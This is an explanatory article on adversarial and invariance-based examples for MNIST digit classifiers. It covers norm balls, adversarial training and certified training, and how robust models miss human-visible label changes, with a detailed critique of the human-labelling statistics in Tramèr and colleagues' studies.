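# Label-changing images inside standard norm balls, and the tradeoff between sensitivity and invariance in robust classifiers

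## Norm balls and the two ways a classifier can be wrong inside one

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small change to a picture, often too small to see, can change the label a neural network returns. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They have since developed many attacks that produce such pictures and training methods that resist them. In most of this work, they fix a distance and want the classifier to return the same label for every image within that distance of a test image.

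Requiring a classifier to give the same label to every image within a set distance of the original makes sense as long as all those images show the same object. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, some altered images within commonly used distances look like a different digit to people. Models built to be robust get these images wrong because they keep returning the original digit.

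### Measuring the size of a change

MNIST contains 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). An image is a list of 784 brightness values, scaled from 0 (black background) to 1 (white ink), and a change to it is a list of 784 differences. A norm reduces those differences to one number, and three norms are widely used.

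L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel. If one pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and all the others change by 0.1, the distance is 0.3. L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. It ignores how much each one changes, as Xu, Evans and Qi point out in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), so twenty altered pixels give a distance of 20 whether they change slightly or flip from black to white. L2 distance is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If two pixels change by 0.3 and 0.4 and the rest stay the same, the distance is 0.5.

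The three can disagree badly about which of two changes is the bigger one:

| Change to a digit | L-infinity | L0 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 pixels go from 0 to 1 | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| Every pixel moves by 0.3 | 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 |

Adding a pen stroke of 25 pixels makes the largest possible change in L-infinity but quite a small one in L0. A faint haze over the whole image is small in L-infinity and large in L0.

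The norm ball of radius ε around an image contains every image within distance ε of it. Under the L-infinity norm, each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. At ε = 0.3 a black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7, and at ε = 0.4 the gap between ink and background can shrink to 0.2. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which defeats any classifier. They were criticising an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, a figure that only a weak attack could have produced.

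In security research, a threat model states what an attacker may do. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that assigns each change a size, together with a threshold on that size. The norm ball is the simplest case, with a norm as the function and ε as the threshold. It is easy to compute and looks the same around every image and in every direction.

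The norm ball stands in for perceptual similarity, which is harder to define. Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed changes to capture this similarity, and they left fuller notions of it to later research. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. Using the ball relies on the assumption that every image in it has the same true label as the image at its centre. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, write that this assumption underlies most practical approaches to robustness in computer vision.

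### Robust error, adversarial training and certification

The usual score for a classifier f at radius ε is its robust error:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\exists\,\Delta :\ f(x+\Delta)\neq y \ \text{ and } \ \|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\right]$$

Here x is a test image, y is its label, 𝒟 is the distribution that test images come from, and Δ is a change to the image. The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the formula gives the probability that the ball around a random test image contains at least one image that the classifier doesn't label y. Robust accuracy is 100% minus this probability.

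The y in the formula is the label of the *unaltered* image. If some Δ turned a 3 into a clear 5 and the classifier returned 5, the formula would count that as an error. Muthukumar and colleagues argue more generally that robust accuracy measures stability and not correctness, so requiring more stability than the task allows can force wrong answers. Vilucchio and colleagues propose a second quantity, the consistent robust error, to separate stability from correctness. It uses the same formula but allows only changes that leave the true labelling rule's score for the image unchanged, and it can never exceed the ordinary robust error. They can compute it because they study linear classifiers with a known true rule, but nobody has such a rule for handwritten digits.

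A ball contains far too many images to check individually, so adversarial training searches it instead. Mądry and colleagues framed this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the change within the ball that raises the network's loss the most, and the outer problem is to adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss at that worst point. For the inner problem they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point in the ball. At each step, PGD computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, moves every pixel slightly in that direction, and pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than the ball allows. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3. The network then trains on the resulting image *with the original label attached*, regardless of what the image now looks like.

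Adversarial training worked well by the standard measure. A network trained only on ordinary digits fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a crude one-step attack at radius 0.3, while the adversarially trained one kept 89.3% under the strongest attack in the 2017 tests. Progress since then has been modest, mostly because there was little room for improvement. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 93.83% for an adversarially trained network at the same radius against AutoAttack, today's standard set of attacks.

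A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, because a better attack may exist. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, while certification needs an upper bound. The simplest way to get an upper bound is interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel with a range. At ε = 0.3, a pixel of 0.5 becomes the range from 0.2 to 0.8. The method then computes the lowest and highest values that each unit in the first layer could produce from these ranges. For instance, a unit that subtracts one such pixel from another must produce a value between −0.6 and 0.6. Those ranges feed the next layer, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct digit is still above the highest possible score for every other digit, no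 image in the ball can change the network's answer. The computed ranges are wider than the true ones because the method ignores how units depend on each other, so a robust network can still fail the test. Certified training trains the network to keep its ranges narrow enough to pass.

Zhang and colleagues reached a verified error on MNIST of 7.02% at ε = 0.3 and 12.06% at ε = 0.4, so they proved that the network's prediction stays constant across the ball for about 93% and 88% of test digits. Seven years later, the best result that Melis and colleagues list at ε = 0.3 is 93.98%, one point higher. Their verifier could not certify the adversarially trained network just mentioned on any of the first ten digits within its limit of 1,000 seconds. A certificate is thus much stronger evidence than survival of an attack, but it is a proof about the network's arithmetic and rests on the assumption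 that the original label is correct across the whole ball.

### The oracle and the two definitions

Deciding whether a label has changed requires true labels for images outside the dataset. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, assume a labelling oracle 𝒪 that assigns every possible image either a class or the symbol ⊥, for images that nobody could label. In practice the oracle is a panel of people. The ⊥ symbol is needed because a random list of 784 brightness values almost never looks like a digit, and neither does a uniform grey square. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly uses a ground-truth classifier that returns 0 for "nonrelevant" inputs. The oracle also labels many images that would never appear in MNIST, such as a smudged or doctored 7 that people can still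 read easily, and a robust classifier should give such images the same label that people do.

Both definitions start from a test image x that the classifier gets right, so that f(x) = 𝒪(x).

- An ε-bounded *sensitivity adversarial example* is an image x\* with f(x\*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε.
- An ε-bounded *invariance adversarial example* is an image x\* with f(x\*) = f(x), 𝒪(x\*) ≠ 𝒪(x), 𝒪(x\*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε.

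A classifier makes a sensitivity error when its answer changes but the true label does not, and an invariance error when the true label changes but its answer does not. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate an invariance error with an MNIST image of a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels are changed. Overly invariant models label both images 3.

The formal definition of a sensitivity example does not refer to the oracle's label for x\*. It relies on the assumption that the true label is the same everywhere in the ball. Under that assumption, invariance examples exist only beyond ε, so the two definitions do not conflict. But if the ball contains some x\* with a different true label, no classifier can avoid both kinds of example there. A classifier that switches to the new, correct label has a sensitivity example under the formal definition, and one that keeps the old label has an invariance example.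 The plain-words definition avoids this problem because it does not count a correct switch as an error.

The condition 𝒪(x\*) ≠ ⊥ excludes trivial cases, such as a 3 faded until it is illegible. A classifier that still returns 3 for that image has missed no right answer, because there is none.

The distance bound matters even more, because without it every ordinary misclassification would count as an invariance example. Suppose a classifier misreads an 8 in the test set as a 3. If we replace any 3 that it reads correctly with that 8, the true label changes but the classifier's answer is still 3. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) had already noticed, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, that when changes can be any size, the two kinds of error pick out the same images and differ only in the point of comparison. The misread 8 is a sensitivity error when compared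 with a correctly read 8, and an invariance error when compared with a correctly read 3. With a bound, the comparison has to be with a nearby image.

### A classifier that never changes its answer

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, build intuition for invariance errors with a classifier that labels every image a 3. When the starting image is a genuine 3, no change of any size in any norm alters the label, so the classifier makes no sensitivity errors. But every nearby image that people would read as another digit is an invariance error, and no classifier could make more of these errors from the same starting images.

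A classifier that always predicts the same class is right about only one digit in ten, and its robust error is around 90% because robust error also includes mistakes on unaltered images. Training can still produce such a classifier. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks converged to predicting a single fixed class, although ordinary training could have made the same networks accurate.

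Jacobsen and colleagues concluded in the 2019 paper that the familiar tradeoff between accuracy and robustness is incomplete, and that one has to track accuracy, sensitivity and invariance separately. The more worrying case is a classifier that is constant only in patches, predicting 3 throughout the ball around each test 3 and 7 throughout the ball around each test 7. Its accuracy and robust accuracy can both be excellent even if the patches include images that people would label differently.

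### Where the idea came from, and why the tests use MNIST

Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) studied image changes with no size limit. They built a network that can run backwards, from its final layer to an image. Some of the numbers in that layer, the logits, decide the label, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the logits of one image with the ignored numbers of a second and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, all 1,000 output probabilities stayed the same while the visible object changed completely. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on ResNet-152, a conventional network that cannot run backwards. This was striking evidence that classifiers can ignore visible changes, but because the method replaced nearly the whole picture, it did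 not show whether something similar could happen within the small distances where robust models are meant to give a constant answer.

Carlini, Tramèr and Papernot joined the earlier researchers for the 2019 workshop paper, which examined label changes inside the norm ball. The team altered MNIST digits in two ways. One limited the change to each pixel to 0.3, and the other set no limit in advance but kept the number of changed pixels small. People then labeled the altered images, and a good share no longer passed for the original digit. The paper's formal definition still did not require a bound. The version that the group presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020 included a bound in the definition. It also added a larger L-infinity radius, digits altered by hand, and tests of the certified model of Zhang and colleagues.

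Both papers concede that MNIST is usually a poor choice for research on adversarial examples, but testing whether a model's stability extends past a change of label requires a model that is robust over a ball large enough to contain such a change. MNIST's classes are well separated and nearly all its pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white is immune to most L-infinity changes below 0.5, a trick with no obvious counterpart for colour photographs. This simplicity also made MNIST the only image task in 2020 on which models were robust at radii of any real size, and many researchers regarded robust classification there as close to solved. The method that gave Mądry and colleagues 89.3% robust accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 gave 45.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03.

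Accuracy on the harder tasks has since risen a good deal at the same radii. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a robust accuracy of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, while the ImageNet models in the survey face only 4/255. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is lower, at 35.84% for the method of Melis and colleagues and 40.39% for a specialised architecture in their comparison. The MNIST radius of 0.3, still a standard setting for new certified models, is roughly ten times the CIFAR-10 radius.

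## How label-changing digits are made, and how people label them

Showing that a norm ball contains a different digit requires producing that digit and having people label it. Tramèr and colleagues searched for the smallest change Δ to a test image x such that 𝒪(x + Δ) ≠ 𝒪(x), where 𝒪(x) is the label people give x. PGD can't do this search because it follows the gradient of a network's loss, and no one can compute a gradient for human judgments. The team instead started from images whose labels they already knew. MNIST's training set contains thousands of 3s, and some are fairly close to a given test 8. The nearest 3 gives a rough direction in which to change the 8.

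The search doesn't use a classifier, mainly because human labels are expensive. The team made one collection of images, asked people to label it, and then tested every model on it. An image counts as a success when people see a new digit in it, regardless of what any model predicts. Each success therefore shows that the ball around that test digit contains an image people label differently, a result that applies even to models nobody has trained yet. But the images don't target any particular model's weaknesses, and an attack designed for one model might be more effective against it.

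### Changing a few pixels completely

The L0 version of the search changes as few pixels as possible, each by any amount. Jacobsen and colleagues described it in an appendix to the 2019 paper, using the example of an 8 that becomes a 3.

The procedure first excludes every training digit that is also an 8, which leaves roughly 54,000 images of other digits. It then makes many versions of each one, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels horizontally or vertically, sheared (slanted sideways) by up to 20%, and resized by up to 50%. This helps because counting differing pixels is a crude way to compare handwriting. Two identical 3s drawn a few pixels apart can differ in most of their ink. When a 3 is tilted and resized to lie on top of the 8, the two share most of their strokes, and the pixels that still differ are more likely to be the ones that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

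All this assumes that the transformations don't change the digit's label. A large rotation can change it, as when half a turn makes a 6 into a 9, but a 20-degree rotation is small. The team checked the assumption with people and dropped any candidate that violated it.

From all these versions the procedure picks the one closest to the source image x:

$$x' = \underset{t(z)}{\arg\min}\ \|t(z)-x\|_0 \quad\text{over training images } z \text{ with a different label and allowed transformations } t$$

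In the example, x′ is a 3. Replacing the 8 with this 3 would change the label, but it would also make changes unrelated to the difference between the two digits, such as a thicker line or a longer tail. The remaining steps remove those changes.

The procedure marks each pixel where x and x′ differ by more than 0.5, a threshold that Jacobsen and colleagues call arbitrary. A pixel that goes from ink to background is marked, while one that is 0.9 in one image and 0.7 in the other keeps its original value. Spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping points by how closely they are connected, then sorts the marked pixels into patches. The 8 and the 3 differ in three patches, each of which can be applied or left out, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations, including the one that changes nothing.

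The paper shows three of the eight. One fails to turn the 8 into a 3. Another succeeds but wastes pixels on the bottom of the 3, where the extra ink makes no difference to how anyone would read it. The last succeeds with the smallest change. Only one of the three patches matters for the label, and the other two are differences in handwriting. (The printed formula adds the marks themselves to the image, which could only brighten it. Opening the loops of an 8 means erasing ink, so the procedure presumably copies the pixel values of x′ inside the chosen patches.)

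Choosing among the combinations by eye would be slow, so the team automated the choice by scoring how likely each candidate would be as an image of a given digit. They computed the scores with the generator from an AC-GAN, a type of neural network trained to generate images of a requested class. This generator is the only learned model in the procedure, and it isn't one of the classifiers the team later tested. Selecting patches this way halved the number of changed pixels on average. The attack also succeeded more often when the team first removed the 20% of training digits that looked least typical of their class.

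The 2020 paper reports that successful images differ from their originals in an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels, or about 3%, with a median of 25. The 2019 paper gives the same two figures in a passage about 1,000 generated images but doesn't restrict them to the successful ones, so it isn't entirely clear which images they describe. The search takes several minutes per image, nearly all of it spent on the alignment, and the team did not try to speed it up.

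### Changing every pixel a little

Under the L-infinity norm there is no reason to choose between patches, because changing one pixel doesn't use up the allowance of any other. The procedure is therefore much simpler. It builds the same collection of transformed training digits but looks only at certain target classes, which the team chose by trying them out. For a 1, the target is always a 7 or a 4. It then moves every pixel of the source towards the corresponding pixel of the target, as far as the radius allows:

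$$x^*_i = x_i + \max\big(-\varepsilon,\ \min(\varepsilon,\ x'_i - x_i)\big)$$

Here i indexes the pixels, and x* is the point in the ball closest to the target x′. At ε = 0.3, a pixel that is 0.5 in the source and 0.6 in the target changes to 0.6, while a pixel that differs by more than 0.3 moves only 0.3 toward its target value.

That limit explains why this attack is weaker. At ε = 0.3, ink stays white where the two digits overlap, fades to 0.7 where it belongs only to the old digit, and reaches 0.3 where it belongs only to the new one. The old strokes are therefore still more than twice as bright as the new ones. At ε = 0.4 the values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the difference is much smaller. The limit also helps explain the choice of target. A 7 or a 4 can reuse the long stroke of a 1 and needs mostly new ink, so there is less leftover ink to reveal the original digit. An L0 change doesn't limit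 how much each pixel can change, so it can erase a stroke completely or draw one in full white.

The team also made images by hand, using an editor they built that allows changes to individual pixels but enforces the norm limit. One author altered each of 50 random test digits until, in that author's judgement, its class had changed. Unlike the algorithm, the author could decide which stroke to weaken and which gap to fill, and could draw a shape that matches no digit in the training set. But someone who has just turned a 4 into a 9 will see a 9 more easily than a stranger would, so people who didn't know the intended class had to label the images.

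### The study with 40 readers

Forty people each classified 100 digits. Half of these were unmodified MNIST test images, and the rest were a random selection from the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the readers agreed on a label and that label differed from the original. Their published rates were:

| Images | Number of images | Label changed | 95% interval |
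|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100 | 0% | 0–4% |
| L0, algorithm | 100 | 55% | 45–64% |
| L-infinity 0.3, algorithm | 100 | 21% | 14–30% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 50 | 26% | 16–40% |
| L-infinity 0.4, algorithm | 100 | 37% | 28–47% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 50 | 88% | 76–94% |

The published table has no intervals. The intervals shown here are calculated from the number of images alone, treating the images as a random sample of MNIST. They also assume that the author made 50 images by hand at each of the two radii, which fits the percentages but isn't stated.

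The unmodified digits served as a check on the readers. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100, and over 90% agreed on the other two. People clicking at random, or who struggled to read MNIST digits, couldn't have produced that result, so the disagreement over the altered images comes from the images. Such a check is worth having, since *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) excluded 154 of 400 participants based on check trials in a much larger digit-reading experiment.

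At a radius of 0.3, the hand-made images succeeded about five points more often than the algorithm's, a difference well within chance. The author who drew them meant to change the class every time, but the people who labeled them agreed that it had changed about a quarter of the time. At 0.4, the hand-made images succeeded 88% of the time and the algorithm's 37%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The extra 0.1 evidently gave a skilled person enough room to make a convincing new digit in most cases, while the algorithm's fixed method of blending towards an existing digit used much of that room ineffectively.

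Few people labeled each altered image. In the 2019 version of the study, 40 people each labeled 50 altered images, which gives 2,000 answers for 200 images, or about ten per image if the images were spread evenly. The 2020 collection was about twice as large, so each image received about five answers if the total was still 2,000. With so few answers, the label of a borderline image is unreliable. For example, an image that 60% of all people would read as the new digit should fail the 70% rule, but with ten labelers it would pass about 38% of the time. Such errors occur in both directions and partly cancel in the overall rate. The 2025 experiment had the same problem despite its size, because its 116,715 usable answers were spread over 19,943 deliberately ambiguous digits, or about six per image.

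The 2019 paper also doesn't report how large the images appeared on the screen or how long people looked at them. Both could affect how people labeled the L-infinity images, because the new strokes in those images are faint grey lines beside brighter ones.

### Counts that don't add up

The written results for the L0 attack contain an arithmetic error. According to the 2020 text, at least 70% of readers agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 images, at least 70% agreed on the original label for 34, and there was no consensus on 18, which adds up to 107. The 2019 text gives counts of 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100, but its table gives a success rate of 55%. Someone seems to have changed the 48 to 55 in 2020 to match the table without adjusting the other two counts. The error also appears in the conference proceedings.

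The L-infinity results at 0.3 have a similar discrepancy. The 2019 text reports that readers agreed the label had changed for 14 images and hadn't changed for 74, with no consensus on the other 12. The table, however, gives 21%.

The most likely explanation is that the papers mix two rules. According to both versions, the team divided the images by plurality before testing the models. An image counted as changed if the most common answer was a new digit, even if fewer than 70% of readers gave it, so some images without a consensus became successes. Counting seven of the 18 undecided L0 images as successes would raise the L0 figure from 48 to 55, and counting seven of the 12 undecided L-infinity images would raise the L-infinity figure from 14 to 21.

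Other numbers in the 2020 paper support this. For each model, the team reports the share of successful images on which the model agreed with the human label. At a radius of 0.3, these shares include 33% and 5%, which correspond to 7 and 1 out of 21 images but to no whole number out of 14. The L0 shares include 80% and 47%, which correspond to 44 and 26 out of 55 images but to no whole number out of 48. The team therefore almost certainly tested the models on sets of 55 and 21 images, and the success rates in the table are probably plurality rates. Under the stricter rule that the paper announces, the rates would be 48% and 14%.

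The difference hardly matters for the claim that such images exist, since 14 clear cases in 100 establish it as well as 21 do. It matters more for the formal definition, which excludes images that nobody could label. A reader who has to name a digit will name one even for a smudge, and the 2019 paper doesn't mention any option to decline. The 70% rule compensates for this because readers will usually disagree about a smudge, but the plurality rule doesn't. If four readers out of ten call an image a 9, three call it a 4 and the others pick something else, the plurality label is 9, although ⊥ would be fairer. Up to a third of the "changed" images at 0.3, and about one in eight of the L0 ones, may be doubtful in this way.

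The remaining rows of the table can't be corrected in the same way, because the papers don't give separate counts for them. According to the text, at least 70% of readers agreed on a new label for 88% of the hand-made images at 0.4. But the text gives the same figures for the 55 L0 images, so they aren't conclusive. A recount from the individual answers would settle the question.

### What the success rates measure

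Each success shows that the ball around one test digit contains an image that people read as a different digit. When an attempt fails, a different procedure, target or set of transformations might still find such an image, so the rates are lower bounds on the share of test digits that have a label-changing neighbour, apart from the sampling error and the doubtful images just described. These bounds can be loose: at 0.4, the algorithm's rate was only 37%, but the hand-made images show that most digits have a label-changing neighbour in the ball.

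At a radius of 0.3, which researchers use most on MNIST, between 14% and 26% of attempts succeeded, depending on the method and the counting rule. Here too, the true share of digits with a label-changing neighbour could be much higher, but the study doesn't show that it is. The best available evidence is that the person who made images by hand far outperformed the algorithm at 0.4 but not at 0.3, which suggests that the smaller ball contains fewer convincing alternatives. This evidence is weak, because one person made all the images and someone more skilled or patient might have done better.

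The 55% success rate for L0 doesn't apply to a ball of any fixed radius, because the search had no upper limit on the size of the change. If the median successful change is 25 pixels, about half of the successful images lie outside a ball of radius 25, so the rate for that radius is closer to 27%, or about 24% by the stricter count. These are also lower bounds, because an attack designed for a fixed radius could choose its changes differently. For example, it could skip the nearest 3 and use a digit that needs fewer decisive pixels.

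Jacobsen and colleagues also noticed that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. An average over 100 random test digits doesn't show these differences, and a sample with about ten examples of each digit is too small to measure them. A rate of 21% could mean that every digit has a modest chance of having a label-changing neighbour, or that a few kinds of digit nearly always have one and the rest never do.

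In the 2019 study, the L0 and L-infinity attacks started from the same 100 test digits, so the higher L0 rate can't be due to an easier set of originals. This makes the comparison firmer than the sample sizes suggest. But the difference also depends on how much each attack was allowed to change, and there is no natural way to say whether changing up to 25 pixels is a larger or smaller allowance than changing every pixel by up to 0.3.

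### Use of the images since 2020

The team released its attack code, the altered images and the labels people gave them, so that others could test new models without running another study. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports that the pixel editor is not public. Anyone who wants more hand-made images of the same kind has to build a new editor.

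Rauter and colleagues used the 100 released hand-made images as a test set and scored a network as correct when it gave the human label. They also generated 500 new images with the released algorithm and asked ten people to label them, because the algorithm's own labels were unreliable. In the original study, too, a large share of the algorithm's images did not pass for a new digit.

Altering a digit by hand does not guarantee that its label changes. If the 100 hand-made images in their test set are the 50 made at each radius, the published rates imply that 13 of the first 50 and 44 of the second changed label. The other 43 still look like the original digit to most people or have no agreed label. A network that repeats the original label is right on many of these 43, so a score over all 100 combines the ability to notice a real change of digit with the ability to ignore an unsuccessful attempt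 at one.

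## What robust and certified models answer on the altered digits

After people had labelled the altered digits, Tramèr and colleagues ran six classifiers on those whose label had changed and counted how often each classifier agreed with the human label. On unmodified MNIST digits, all six agree with people 99% of the time.

### Six models and two scores

The undefended model is a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. Two others use the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues introduced. L-infinity PGD is trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and L2 PGD against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2. L0 Sparse, by Mitali Bafna and colleagues (2018), rebuilds each image from its few strongest wave patterns (a sparse Fourier transform), which removes most of the effect of a handful of altered pixels. ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), by Lukas Schott and colleagues (2019),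 learns a separate generative model of each digit and returns the digit whose model reproduces the image best. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to black or white.

The table gives two scores for each model. "Robust" is the standard robust accuracy, which counts the original label as correct everywhere in the ball. "Agrees" is the share of label-changing images for which the model returned the new digit. An asterisk marks images whose changes fall outside the range the model was designed to resist.

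| Model | L0, 25 pixels: robust | L0 images: agrees | L-infinity 0.3: robust | L-infinity 0.3: agrees | L-infinity 0.4: robust | L-infinity 0.4: agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| L0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19%* | 0% | 27%* |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| L-infinity PGD | 0% | 56%* | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16%* |
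| L2 PGD | 40% | 27%* | 1% | 5%* | 0% | 19%* |

On the L0 images, the undefended network returned the new digit 80% of the time and L0 Sparse only 38%, although L0 Sparse is much more robust by the usual measure. At an L-infinity radius of 0.3, the undefended network matched the human label on a third of the images. The two models with high robust accuracy at that radius, L-infinity PGD and Binary-ABS, matched it on none. In all fifteen of the table's comparisons between a robust model and the undefended one, the robust model matched the human label less often.

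All six models agreed with people more often at 0.4 than at 0.3. A larger change to the image is more likely to change a model's answer, so a model is more likely to keep its original answer when the label change fits inside the smaller ball.

Robust accuracy depends on the worst image in the ball, while agreement depends on one particular image chosen without regard to the model. A robust accuracy of 0% means that for nearly every test digit an attack found some change that alters the network's answer. Most other changes of the same size may leave the answer as it was, and the undefended network missed the new digit on 14 of the 21 images at 0.3. High robust accuracy, however, limits agreement, because a model that gives the original label throughout a ball can't return the new digit for any image in it. L-infinity PGD kept the original label under attack for 92% of test digits at 0.3, so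 it was unlikely to get more than one or two of the 21 images right.

Between these extremes, robustness and agreement with people are only loosely related. Tramèr and colleagues write that the models most robust to L0 changes (L0 Sparse, Binary-ABS and L2 PGD) agree with people least. But in their results ABS is slightly more robust than L2 PGD (43% against 40%) and still has the second-highest agreement on the L0 images. The rank correlation between the two L0 columns is −0.43, which could easily be chance with only six models.

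A wrong answer on an altered digit is an invariance error only if the model gave the original label. Jacobsen and colleagues stated in 2019 that every wrong answer was the original label. The 2020 paper states only that the model did not give the new label, so a few of the wrong answers may be some third digit.

### Why a robust model misses a visible stroke

Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the L-infinity problem with a toy classifier that rounds every pixel at 0.5 and passes the black-and-white result to an ordinary network. Rounding barely lowers accuracy on MNIST.

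At a radius of 0.3, the old digit's ink fades only to 0.7 and the new digit's ink reaches only 0.3. People can see both changes, but rounding turns 0.7 back into 1 and 0.3 back into 0. The altered image and the original become the same list of 784 numbers, so no network placed after the rounding step could tell them apart. The same happens at 0.4. Jacobsen and colleagues show pairs of images, such as a 1 and a 4, that look very different to people but are identical after rounding. The toy classifier gives both images the original label with high confidence.

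Only pixels that start fairly close to 0.5, mostly at the edges of strokes, can cross the threshold. This makes the classifier very robust to L-infinity noise but also makes it miss the new digit, because rounding erases a faint pen stroke just as it erases a faint haze of the same L-infinity size.

Binary-ABS includes this rounding step, which helps explain why it got 0 of 21 images right at 0.3 and 3 of 37 at 0.4. It did much better on the L0 images, at 47%, because rounding leaves a new full-white stroke unchanged. L-infinity PGD has no explicit rounding step, but its training encourages similar behaviour. The training images contain faded ink and grey marks wherever these raise the loss most, always with the original label, so the network learns to give little weight to grey marks of up to about 0.3. L-infinity PGD also did much better on the L0 images, at 56%.

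### How much 55, 21 and 37 images can show

The agreement percentages are based on 55 L0 images, 21 L-infinity images at 0.3, and 37 at 0.4. At 0.3, each image accounts for almost five percentage points. The undefended network's 33% is 7 out of 21, with a 95% interval of 17% to 55%. The 0 out of 21 for L-infinity PGD is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

Both models answered the same 21 images, so the right comparison is a paired one, which uses only the images that exactly one of the two models got right. There are seven of these, and the undefended network won them all. If each model had an even chance of winning such an image, a split as lopsided as 7 to 0 would occur with probability

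$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{7}\approx 0.016$$

That would be decent evidence if it came from a single planned comparison, but it is one of fifteen. Up to a third of the 21 images also lack a clear human consensus, and several of those could be among the undefended network's seven successes.

The L0 result is firmer. The undefended network got 44 of the 55 images right and L0 Sparse got 21. The paper doesn't report how many images both got right, but L0 Sparse can have beaten the undefended network on at most the 11 images that network missed. Even then the split would be 34 to 11, and a split that uneven has a probability below 0.001 under the same assumption.

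A more serious doubt concerns the undefended network. In the 2019 paper, the baseline agreed with people on only 54% of the L0 images and none of the L-infinity images at 0.3. The five robust models have the same L0 scores in both papers, so presumably the images were the same and only the baseline had changed. With the older baseline, ABS (58%) and L-infinity PGD (56%) score slightly higher than the undefended network on L0 images. The 2019 results at 0.3 allow almost no comparison, because L2 PGD got one image right and the other models got none. Between the two papers, ABS also rose from 0% to 14% at 0.3 and L0 Sparse from 0% to 19%, and the 2020 paper doesn't explain why.

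The two undefended baselines therefore differ by 26 points on the L0 images, more than the gap between the better baseline and either ABS or L-infinity PGD. At 0.3 the baselines differ by 33 points, which is as large as any gap in the 2020 comparison. So some ordinary networks, but not all, agree with people far more often than the robust models do. The six-model comparison can't show how much agreement a network loses because of robust training, since the models also differ in architecture and image processing.

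### The same network at different training radii

A better-controlled experiment in the 2020 paper keeps the architecture fixed and varies the training radius. Tramèr and colleagues trained the network design of Mądry and colleagues against L-infinity changes with radii from 0 to 0.4. For the L0 images, they trained a second series against L1 changes with radii from 0 to 15. L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes, so a radius of 15 allows 15 pixels to go from black to white. L1 replaces L0 here because a count of changed pixels has no useful gradient to guide a search.

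Standard robust accuracy in the L-infinity series rose with the training radius:

| Training radius | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

In the L1 series, robust accuracy against changes of 25 pixels rose from 41% at a training radius of 5 to 59% at 10 and 65% at 15. But in both series, agreement with people on the label-changing images fell as the training radius grew. Even networks trained at L-infinity radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

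The protection against attacks stops almost exactly at the training radius, but the added invariance extends beyond it. A network trained at 0.3 keeps 92% robust accuracy at 0.3 and only 7% at 0.4. A network trained at 0.2 has almost no robust accuracy at 0.3, yet it missed the new digit on images at 0.3 and 0.4 more often than the undefended network did. The L-infinity PGD model in the six-model table shows a similar pattern. At 0.4, beyond its training radius, attacks succeed on 93% of test digits, but it still returned the new digit for only 16% of the label-changing images.

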